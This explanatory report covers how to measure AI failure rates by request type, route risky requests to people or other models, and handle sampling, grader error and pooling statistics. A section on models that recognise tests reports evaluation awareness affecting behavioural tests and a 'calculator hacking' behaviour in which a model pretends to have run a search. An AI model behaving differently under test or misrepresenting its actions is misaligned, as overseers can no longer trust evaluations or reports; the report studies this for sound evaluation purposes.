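# Measuring AI reliability by request type and routing requests by predicted risk

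## Average accuracy, request types and risk-based routing

In risk-based routing, software estimates how likely an AI system is to fail on each incoming request, and either sends the riskier requests to another model, a person or an extra check, or refuses them. The operator has to measure how often the system fails and on which requests, and a single accuracy figure does not show the latter.

A hypothetical insurer's customers send an AI assistant 100,000 requests a month. Most are about accounts, such as changing an address. The rest are about bills, medicines that a health policy may cover, and legal questions. The insurer defined these four request types before anyone looked at the results, and it counts an answer as a failure when a qualified grader marks it wrong. In practice, the failure rates would be estimates from a graded sample, each with a margin of error, but in this example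 they are exact.

| Request type | Requests a month | Failure rate | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 60,000 | 1% | 600 |
| Billing | 25,000 | 4% | 1,000 |
| Medicines | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Law | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 |
| All requests | 100,000 | 3.6% | 3,600 |

The overall failure rate is the average of the four rates, weighted by each request type's share of the traffic: 0.60 × 1% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.10 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.6%. The insurer could truthfully advertise an assistant that is right 96.4% of the time, even though it gets one legal question in five wrong. Only one request in twenty is about law, so the failure rate on legal questions has little effect on the average. If it were 30% instead of 20%, the overall rate would rise from 3.6% to 4.1%.

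Billing, medicines and law each produce 1,000 failures, but they differ in how many requests a reviewer would have to read to avoid each failure. A reviewer who took over every law request would read five requests per failure avoided, compared with 25 for billing and 100 for accounts. A different assistant that failed on 3.6% of every type would have the same overall accuracy, but taking over its law requests would avoid 180 failures instead of 1,000. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools: accuracy cannot distinguish an agent whose failures fall on particular tasks from one that fails just as often but at random.

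### The parts of a routed system

Suppose a customer asks an insurer's assistant whether the insurer may refuse a claim she reported two days late. A classifier first assigns the request to a type, here law. An assessor, a separate model that predicts whether the assistant (the main model) will succeed, then gives the request a risk score, which is higher when failure is more likely. The assistant answers if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise the request goes to safer handling, which for this insurer might be a paralegal. Graders later mark the outcomes of a random sample of requests, and the insurer uses the resulting failure rates to set the threshold.

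The simplest version uses the failure rate of the request type as the score, so it needs no assessor. With a threshold of 15%, all law requests go to the paralegal. The main model keeps 95,000 requests, a coverage of 95%, and fails on 2,600 of them, so the accepted failure rate is 2.7%. With a threshold of 5%, the main model also stops handling medicines requests, which lowers coverage to 85% and the accepted failure rate to 1.9%.

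Routing by type alone is crude, because the assistant would have answered 4,000 of the 5,000 law requests that the paralegal reads correctly. Those 4,000 are false alarms, and the failures that remain with the main model are misses. A score that separated correct from incorrect answers within a type would achieve the same reduction in the accepted failure rate with fewer diversions. The accepted failure rate also excludes the paralegal's mistakes, so it is not the failure rate that customers as a whole experience.

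### Capability, reliability, confidence and harm

Capability is whether a system can ever do a task, and reliability is how often it does the task in use. Running the same request more than once can show the difference. Suppose an assistant fails on 20% of law requests in a single run. If each request has a 20% chance of failing on every run, independently of earlier runs, then over five runs the assistant would succeed at least once on 99.97% of requests, which looks like near-perfect capability, but would succeed all five times on only 33%. If it instead always fails on the same fifth of requests and never on the others, both figures are 80%.

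Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs on which the agent succeeds at a task. The score is 0.36 for the assistant that fails at random and 1 for the one that always fails on the same fifth of requests. The second assistant is much better suited to routing because its failures depend consistently on the request, so an assessor could learn to predict them.

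Real agents often fail at random. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again under identical conditions. Over the two years, accuracy rose substantially, but the combined reliability score rose only slightly. This trend is the weaker finding because it depends on how the researchers weighted their measures, and the customer-service set has only 26 tasks. The inconsistency between identical runs can be observed without any weighting.

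In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the same work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that reliability would stop mattering if accuracy were high enough, but they put the accuracy needed for unattended, high-stakes use at 99.9% to 99.999%. That range is their judgement, not a measurement. To reach even 99.9%, the insurer's assistant would have to cut its monthly failures from 3,600 to 100.

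Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence, and that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. By that standard, "20% on law" is shorthand for "this version of the assistant fails this grader's test on one in five of the legal questions that these customers ask". Pan and colleagues also count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the question to a person. This convention is sensible for a routed system, but an assistant that handed over every question would score perfectly, so the reliability figure needs to be reported with the coverage.

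Many models can attach a confidence to an answer, and whether that number works for routing depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well a score ranks failures above successes. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. An assistant that attached 96.4% confidence to every answer would be perfectly calibrated over the month, but its confidence would be useless for routing because every answer would have the same score, giving an AUC of 0.5. The insurer would do better to use the four type-level failure rates, which give an AUC of 0.78.

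The distinction between calibration and discrimination matters in practice because the two have not improved together. When Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after finishing a task, recent models were noticeably better calibrated than early ones. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general-assistant tasks, where it got worse in some of the newest models. A router depends on the ranking that discrimination measures, so better calibration alone would not help it much. An older study of more than 500 image models, summarised by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also found that methods for improving calibration generally did not change other measures of reliability.

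The failure rate counts every failure equally, regardless of harm. A wrong due date on a bill means a phone call for the customer, while a wrong statement about two medicines may put her in hospital. Rabanser and colleagues score safety as 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the breaches, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. If the insurer rated billing errors low and medicines errors high, 1,000 medicines failures would weigh four times as much as 1,000 billing failures. The researchers keep this score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

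An operator also cannot always tell from the type of request how serious an error would be. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Most airlines would probably have classified that question as routine.

### Risk of failure and risk of misuse

So far, risk has meant the chance that the model fails. People who work on AI safety often use the same word for the chance that the user means harm, and operators route requests based on both. Rabanser and colleagues observe that safety evaluation in machine learning has concentrated on whether models comply with harmful requests, which is a separate question from what happens when a model fails at a legitimate one.

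A customer might ask the insurer's assistant how to describe an old back injury so that it passes for a new one. The assistant may well give a fluent and accurate answer, so the risk of failure is low, but the risk of misuse is high. By contrast, the customer with the late claim means no harm, but the assistant may well get her question wrong.

A stronger model is a good choice for the late claim, but it would help the fraudster more ably. Refusing would withhold that help, but the same response to the late claim would leave the honest customer with nothing. A lawyer can check the answer about the late claim, whereas no grader can observe what someone intended. Unlike the honest customer, a fraudster also has a motive to reword the request until its score drops, so a classifier's record on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well it will detect fraudsters. An operator who merges both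 risks into one score cannot tell from that score whether to use a stronger model or refuse.

### Routing before and after the answer

A router can decide from the request alone, before the main model runs, or from both the request and the model's answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to predict, describes both designs and calls the component that declines a rejector. A "separated" rejector filters requests before they reach the model. It works with any model and avoids running the model on requests that will go elsewhere. A "dependent" rejector uses the model's output, usually through a confidence measure, and is only as good as that measure.

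Hendrickx and colleagues base the choice of design on the reason for declining an input. Some inputs are novel, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and a filter can detect them without using the model. Others are ambiguous. They look ordinary, but the model has not learned how they relate to the right answer, and Hendrickx and colleagues say that detecting them generally takes information from the model. This distinction is less clear for the insurer, because its 20% failure rate on law comes from the assistant's own graded answers but is available before the assistant answers the next question. An assessor that learns from past outcomes can therefore use information about the model in a decision made before the model answers.

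Waiting until the assistant has written a draft still has advantages. If its draft on the late claim relies on a clause that the policy does not contain, only a check on the draft can catch the error. The drawback is that the work on a discarded draft is wasted and the answer is delayed. For an agent that acts, the check must also come before the action takes effect, because reviewing a refund after it has gone out is too late to prevent it.

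A router can also intervene partway through an answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes that a small model hand over to a larger one as soon as a running estimate of its chance of success falls below a threshold. A test on one pair of real coding models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, confirmed two of the paper's three preregistered predictions. At equal cost, handing over midway did better than routing after the answer. Because this is a single-author preprint that tested only one pair of real models, it shows that the approach can work but gives little evidence of how widely it does.

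### From character readers to language-model cascades

The option to decline dates back to Chow (1957), *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, which studied machines that read printed characters, such as numerals in magnetic ink on cheques. A worn character might resemble two numerals, so Chow gave the machine one decision for each possible character and one more for rejecting the input. The full text, which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), assigns a weight to every outcome, with the largest for a misreading, a smaller one for a rejection and the smallest for a correct reading. Chow worried most about undetected errors. Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives the modern form of Chow's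 rule, which is to reject when the probability of the most likely answer is below 1 − λ. Here λ is the loss from a rejection, on a scale where a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0. Giving an answer that is right with probability *p* has an average loss of 1 − *p*, so rejecting is better whenever 1 − *p* exceeds λ. If a paralegal's review costs the insurer 0.15 times as much as a wrong answer, λ is 0.15, and law requests go to the paralegal while medicines requests stay with the assistant.

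Later research on selective classification studies the same trade-off, usually by measuring the failure rate among accepted cases at each level of coverage. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Learning to defer, as Shaikh describes it, sends the case to an outside expert and trains the predictor and the deferral rule together, so the expert's errors also count. In Shaikh's formula for a finished answer, handing over is better when *p* is below *q* − γ/*L*, where *q* is the chance that the expert is right, γ is the penalty for handing over and *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a perfect expert, this is Chow's rule. If the expert is a paralegal who is right 90% of the time and γ/*L* is still 0.15, the cut-off falls from 0.85 to 0.75, so law requests, which the assistant gets right 80% of the time, are better left with the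 assistant.

The idea returned with language models, chiefly as a way to save money. FrugalGPT (2023), in Shaikh's summary, queries models in increasing order of cost until a scorer rates an answer as adequate, so it routes after each answer. RouteLLM uses human preference data to learn which model should receive a request, so it routes before any model answers. A cascade like FrugalGPT can cut costs and keep average quality steady even if it fails on one in five legal questions.

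## What a random held-out sample can show

To estimate its assistant's failure rate, the insurer grades a held-out sample of requests, which it picks at random and doesn't use for training or tuning. Suppose it draws 1,000 of a month's 100,000 requests and its graders mark 36 answers wrong. To conclude that the assistant fails on about 3.6% of all requests and will do the same next month, the insurer must assume five things: it chose the sample purely at random, nobody tuned the assistant on those requests, the graders judged the answers accurately, the assistant handled the sampled requests like any others, and next month's requests come from the same source.

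### What each premise contributes

If the insurer selects the sample at random, the sample will differ from the traffic only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to check. The insurer can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. If it graded only the answers that customers complained about, it would miss every wrong answer that a customer believed.

Exclusions from a sample are easy to overlook. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations, but only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, enterprise accounts and every conversation with an attached file, and they note that their rates best represent this filtered traffic. An insurer that excluded conversations with attachments might miss many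 of its hardest legal questions, because customers often attach the letter they are asking about.

Keeping the sample out of tuning prevents the insurer from mistaking a lucky result for a better assistant. Suppose engineers write ten versions of the assistant's instructions, each with a true failure rate of 3.6% and independent failures. They test all ten on 1,000 requests and keep the version with the fewest failures. That version's measured failure rate would average about 2.7%, even though it is no better than the others. Grading it on a fresh sample removes this bias.

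The 36 answers marked as failures are the real failures only if the grading is correct. A grader might pass a fluent wrong answer or fail a right one. The assistant must also treat the sampled requests like any others. If it recognised a test and took more care, its behaviour on the sample would not be evidence of its behaviour elsewhere.

Applying the estimate to future requests requires one remaining premise, exchangeability. It means that shuffling the held-out and future requests together would not change their joint probability. Random selection guarantees this for the 99,000 ungraded requests from the same month. For next month's requests, exchangeability is an assumption, and a new policy or a model update could make it false. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) bases a routing guarantee on exchangeability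 without assuming any particular distribution of inputs.

### The exact interval and the rule of three

The calculation below assumes that the graded requests are independent draws from one unchanging source. If the insurer instead picked 100 customers and graded ten requests from each, misreading one customer's policy could make all ten answers wrong, so the sample would usually contain less information than 1,000 independent draws.

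Let *p* be the unknown failure rate. The chance of exactly *k* failures in *n* requests is C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* requests fail. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the values of *p* under which the observed count would not be too surprising. For a 95% interval, the upper limit is the *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the *p* at which *k* or more would. For 36 failures in 1,000 requests, the interval runs from about 2.5% to 5%.

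Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial formula rather than a bell-curve approximation, which works badly when failures are few. The 95% means that, over many samples, at least 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Software can compute the upper limit as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

When the graders find no failures, the formula can be solved by hand. The chance of a sample with no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. There is no lower limit to find, so the whole 5% goes to the upper side, and the upper limit is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

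For 0 failures in 300, the rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, and the exact bound is 0.99%. At 90% confidence, Uddin and colleagues get 0.76%. The insurer's account requests have a true failure rate of 1%, and a random sample of 300 of them would contain no failures about 4.9% of the time. So a sample of 300 with no failures is consistent with almost any failure rate up to 1%, including zero.

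### Claims about very rare failures

To claim with 95% confidence that the assistant fails at most once in a million requests, the insurer would need 2,995,731 graded requests without a failure, which is 30 months of its entire traffic. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million. Grading three million answers at five minutes each would take 250,000 hours, or roughly 150 years of one person's work.

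*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this limit at NASA, where the target for some systems was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. If one copy of a system that just meets this target is tested, the expected wait for a failure is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the expected wait to 114 years.

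*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which Littlewood and Strigini published the same year, described the limit in Bayesian terms, using evidence to update a prior opinion. Someone who starts out thinking every failure rate is equally likely, and then sees *n* requests without a failure, should assign a probability of (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1) to the next *n* also having no failures. After 300 requests without a failure, the probability that the next 300 will also have none is about 50%.

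Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as bugs are fixed. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to below 0.001 after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to combine separately written programs and multiply their failure rates. Two models that each fail once in 1,000 requests would fail together once in a million, but only if their failures are independent. Two language models may well fail on the same ambiguous clause, and testing for independence at such low rates would also take millions of requests.

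The limit is weaker for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 16 days. An operator can also run a language model on many requests at once, but someone still has to judge the answers. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an output often takes longer than producing it. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, but probably not practical in all such cases.

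Sample size also limits what AI developers can detect, even with far more traffic than the insurer. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 sampled ChatGPT replies for unknown kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would notice a new behaviour after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours. The smallest rate they could expect to detect was 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. If there were only one behaviour and the audit caught every occurrence, the rule of three would give about one in 233,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. A larger sample would not remove that caveat, because it also applies to settings the tests did not cover.

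### Benchmarks and a service's own requests

A public benchmark can be a poor guide to the insurer's failure rate, even with thousands of carefully graded questions, because its creators chose the questions for other purposes. If a benchmark contained equal numbers of account, billing, medicines and law questions, and the assistant failed on each type exactly as often as it does for the insurer, its failure rate on the benchmark would be 8.75% instead of 3.6%. The insurer could correct for the different mix by reweighting the types, but that would not correct for benchmark questions that are tidier or harder than the ones its customers write.

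*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions (benchmark accuracy) from performance on all potential questions like them (generalized accuracy). The study tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they allow for chance in which questions the benchmark contains. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

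Generalized accuracy still describes only questions that resemble the benchmark's, and a customer's question about a late claim may not resemble them. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of mismatch by forecasting how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT, using either recent ChatGPT conversations or WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 with the recent conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. WildChat consists of real conversations with earlier ChatGPT models, so forecasts based on exam questions could well be less accurate still.

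### Different requests and repeated runs

A measured failure rate varies because another sample would contain different requests and because the same requests might get different answers on another run. Suppose the insurer grades *n* requests and runs each of them *m* times. Let *B* be the variance of the failure probability across requests, and let *W* be the average variance between runs of the same request. The variance of the estimated failure rate is then *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nm*), so extra runs per request shrink only the second term.

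Suppose the insurer tests the two hypothetical assistants from the previous section, which both fail on 20% of law requests, by running 200 law requests five times each, for 1,000 graded answers per assistant. For the assistant that fails at random, *B* is 0 and *W* is 0.16, so the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 1.3 percentage points. For the assistant that always fails on the same fifth of requests, *B* is 0.16 and *W* is 0, so the standard error is 2.8 points, the same as if each request had been run only once. An analyst who treated this second assistant's 1,000 answers as independent would report an interval less than half as wide as it should be. Grading 1,000 different requests once each would give a standard error of 1.3 points for both assistants.

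An insurer that only wants the failure rate should therefore spend its grading budget on new requests, but it needs some repeats to learn which kind of assistant it has. NIST's summary gives an example from two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. Results were more consistent within each question, and varied more from question to question, on word problems about small tables than on puzzles about logical fallacies.

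### Errors by the grader

A larger sample does not reduce the bias from wrong grades. Let *s* be the grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it marks as failures, and let *c* be its specificity, the share of right answers that it marks as right. If the true failure rate is *f*, the share of answers that the grader marks wrong is

*r* = *s* · *f* + (1 − *c*) · (1 − *f*).

Solving for *f* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

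*f* = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. Such graders are increasingly central to AI evaluation, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Realistic error rates are available from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers. Its authors used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. A grader with the same error rates would give the insurer these results:

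| Request type | True failure rate | Share marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1% | 4.0% |
| Billing | 4% | 6.5% |
| Medicines | 10% | 11.6% |
| Law | 20% | 20.0% |
| All requests | 3.6% | 6.2% |

The grader makes account requests look four times as risky as they are, because almost all the answers are right and it wrongly fails 3.2% of right answers. On law requests, the wrong answers it passes happen to cancel out the right answers it fails. Correcting for both kinds of error recovers the overall failure rate: (0.0621 + 0.9681 − 1) / (0.8714 + 0.9681 − 1) = 3.6%.

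In practice the correction is less precise than this, because the insurer would also have to estimate *s* and *c*. Three errors in 94 cases are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 0.7% to 9%. If the true rate were above 6.2%, the corrected failure rate would be negative. The reviewing study included this uncertainty in its intervals by recalculating the result 10,000 times with resampled error rates. It also resampled whole papers rather than individual pairs, because pairs from the same paper are not independent.

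The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the cases it grades as on the cases used to measure them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions answered by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The study scored one grader, Mistral Large, by *s* + *c* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The score was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by this score, so when the score is close to 0, small errors in the assumed rates become large errors in the result. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better model appear worse with high confidence. An insurer that replaces its assistant should therefore check its grader again on the new assistant's answers.

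Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by that number. It starts from a small random set of human grades and uses many machine grades to reduce the chance error. In the version that Fiedler tested, the estimate is

human rate on the small set + λ · (machine rate on the large set − machine rate on the small set),

where λ is a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people grade 1,000 requests and find 4.0% wrong, while the machine marks 6.6% of the same requests wrong and 6.2% of the other 99,000. The small set seems to contain slightly more difficult requests than the rest. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 4.0% + 0.5 × (6.2% − 6.6%) = 3.8%.

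For a grader with the error rates above, 0.5 is close to the best weight. At that weight, adding the 99,000 machine grades to the 1,000 human grades gives about the same precision as 1,700 human grades alone. The machine grades therefore help, but only as much as about 700 more human grades would. In Fiedler's simulations, this method remained reliable as graders got worse, while the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates did not. Both methods treat the human grades as correct, so neither can detect when the insurer's paralegals misread a clause. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, notes that adding questions does not fix disagreement between graders.

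### Models that recognise tests

An insurer whose assistant is already in service can easily meet the equal-treatment premise by letting the assistant answer live requests as usual and drawing the sample afterwards. Because the sample has not been drawn when the assistant answers, nothing yet distinguishes the requests that will be graded from the rest.

Before a release there is no live traffic to sample, and models can usually distinguish conventional tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT traffic. Obvious cues such as exam-style questions seemed to drive most of these judgements. The experiment measured whether the model can recognise a test when asked, not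 whether it does so unprompted or behaves differently. Unprompted reasoning about being evaluated was rarer. It appeared in 1.2% and 26.8% of transcripts from two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018% of real traffic. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests.

To get realistic test requests before a release, Williams and colleagues replayed old conversations. They drew a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to the sampled message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real traffic. Graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the researchers compared the rates with those measured after release.

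OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 13 cases, across three releases, in which the rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The median error of the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay where it was for the previous model. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they saw the outcomes, but after the model's release.

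The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live system, so using real requests was not enough to make the test realistic.

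The same AI graders marked both the replayed and the live replies, so a forecast could match the later measurement even if both were wrong about how often the model misbehaved. A grader that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless replies would add about 100 false positives per 100,000 replies, nearly three times the measured rate of calculator hacking.

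## Estimating failure rates for each request type

The insurer routes requests by type, so it needs a failure rate for each type, and each type has only part of the sample. Suppose the 1,000 graded requests have the same mix as the traffic, and the graders find failures at exactly the true rates. The exact binomial intervals from the previous section are then:

| Request type | Requests graded | Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
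|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 600 | 6 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.2% |
| Billing | 250 | 10 | 4% | 1.9% to 7.2% |
| Medicines | 100 | 10 | 10% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| Law | 50 | 10 | 20% | 10.0% to 33.7% |

With a threshold of 15%, law requests go to the paralegal and medicines requests stay with the assistant. Both intervals contain 15%, so the sample doesn't show whether either decision is correct. It also doesn't establish that the assistant fails more often on law than on medicines, because the 10-point gap has a standard error of 6.4 points. Halving the width of the law interval would take about 200 law requests, and an insurer that sampled purely at random would have to grade 4,000 requests to get them.

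### Choosing how many requests of each type to grade

In stratified sampling, the insurer decides how many requests of each type to grade, then draws that many at random from the type. Let *W* be a type's share of the traffic, *p* its failure rate and *n* the number graded. The estimate of the overall failure rate is the sum over types of *W* times the measured failure rate. Its variance is the sum over types of *W*²*S*²/*n*, where *S* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)) is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail grade.

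Neyman allocation (1934) minimizes that variance for a fixed number of grades. It gives each type a number of grades proportional to *W* × *S*, so large types and types with mixed outcomes get more. For law, *W* × *S* is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.020. The figures for accounts, billing and medicines are 0.060, 0.049 and 0.030, and the four add up to 0.159. Law therefore gets 12.6% of the budget, or 126 requests.

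An insurer that routes by type may care more about the type whose failure rate it knows least precisely. It can minimize the largest of the four standard errors by allocating grades in proportion to *S*², regardless of traffic. This makes the four standard errors equal and gives law 536 of the 1,000 grades.

| Allocation | Accounts | Billing | Medicines | Law | Standard error, overall | Standard error, law |
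|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as traffic | 600 | 250 | 100 | 50 | 0.57 points | 5.7 points |
| Neyman | 376 | 309 | 189 | 126 | 0.50 points | 3.6 points |
| Equal numbers | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.54 points | 2.5 points |
| Best for the worst type | 33 | 129 | 302 | 536 | 1.14 points | 1.7 points |

The last allocation doubles the error in the estimated overall rate. It also leaves only 33 account requests, which would most likely contain no failures, and the insurer could then conclude only that the failure rate for account requests is below about 9%. Grading equal numbers of each type is a good compromise, since it more than halves the error for law and still estimates the overall rate better than a sample that mirrors the traffic. If the sample doesn't mirror the traffic, the insurer must weight each type by its share of traffic when combining the results. Without weighting,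 the last allocation would give an overall failure rate of 14.3%, about four times the true rate.

Grading costs can also differ by type. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) notes that the best allocation divides each type's weight by the square root of its cost per grade. If law answers cost four times as much to grade as the others, their weight would halve.

Neyman allocation requires *S*, which depends on the failure rate the insurer is trying to estimate. The insurer could grade a small pilot first, but a pilot of ten account requests has a 90% chance of containing no failures. In that case, the estimated *S* would be zero, and the formula would give no further grades to account requests, which make up 60% of the traffic. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make estimated Neyman allocation less efficient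 than balanced numbers.

Morikawa and colleagues reduce this danger by treating each variance as uncertain. Before every new grade, their method draws a plausible variance for each type and picks the type where one more grade would help most under those draws. A type with few grades has widely varying draws, so the method keeps choosing it. On a set of online comments, the resulting error was within about 8% of the ideal allocation's and 7% to 14% lower than with equal numbers of grades per type, so an insurer that chose equal numbers would have lost little accuracy. Rules that relied on a sparse pilot could do more than ten times worse than they should.

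Another approach is to estimate the variances with a smaller model. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much the meanings of its answers varied, and used how often its answers agreed to decide how many questions to grade in each group. Across four benchmarks, this cut the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling and saved 22.9% of the grading budget on average. The formula adds 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so it samples one group at most about 1.7 times as heavily as another. This limit may matter, because allocation guided by automatic scores can also increase the error. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), it lowered the error for 13 of 19 systems, but the effects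 ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In one failure, the rule gave too few grades to a group that still contributed much of the uncertainty.

### Pooling information across types

Partial pooling takes the grades as they are and moves each type's estimate towards the overall rate, by more when the type has less data. Statisticians call it empirical Bayes when they estimate the amount of movement from the same data. The formula is

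pooled estimate = *w* × the type's own rate + (1 − *w*) × the overall rate, with *w* = *A*/(*A* + *v*).

Here *v* is the sampling variance of the type's measured rate, and *A* is the variance of the true rates around the overall rate. For law in the original sample, *v* is 0.2 × 0.8/50 = 0.0032. To estimate *A*, the insurer first averages the squared distances of the four measured rates from the overall rate of 3.6%, which gives 0.0079. Chance makes measured rates spread more widely than true ones, so the insurer then subtracts the average sampling variance, 0.0011, and gets 0.0069 from the unrounded figures. The weight for law is then 0.68, and the pooled estimate is 0.68 × 20% + 0.32 × 3.6%, or 14.8%. The estimate for accounts hardly changes because that type has 600 grades.

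An insurer that applied its 15% threshold to the pooled estimate would leave every law request with the assistant, which gets one in five of them wrong. According to *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026), pooling improves a single group's estimate on average only when (1 − *w*)²*d*² is less than (1 − *w*²)*v*, where *d* is the distance between the type's true rate and the overall rate. With law's weight fixed at 0.68, pooling would help only if *d* were below 13 points, but it is 16.4. Pooling therefore raises the typical error for law from 5.7 points to 6.5, and most of the added error understates law's failure rate.

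High failure rates are even easier to miss in rare types. *DIAG* (2026), which estimates how often different mathematics topics yield useful training data, uses a version of the formula for counts. It effectively adds κ imaginary cases at the average rate to each topic. If the insurer set κ to 50, a type with five requests and five failures would get an estimate of 12.4%, although the exact interval from those five requests alone starts at 48%.

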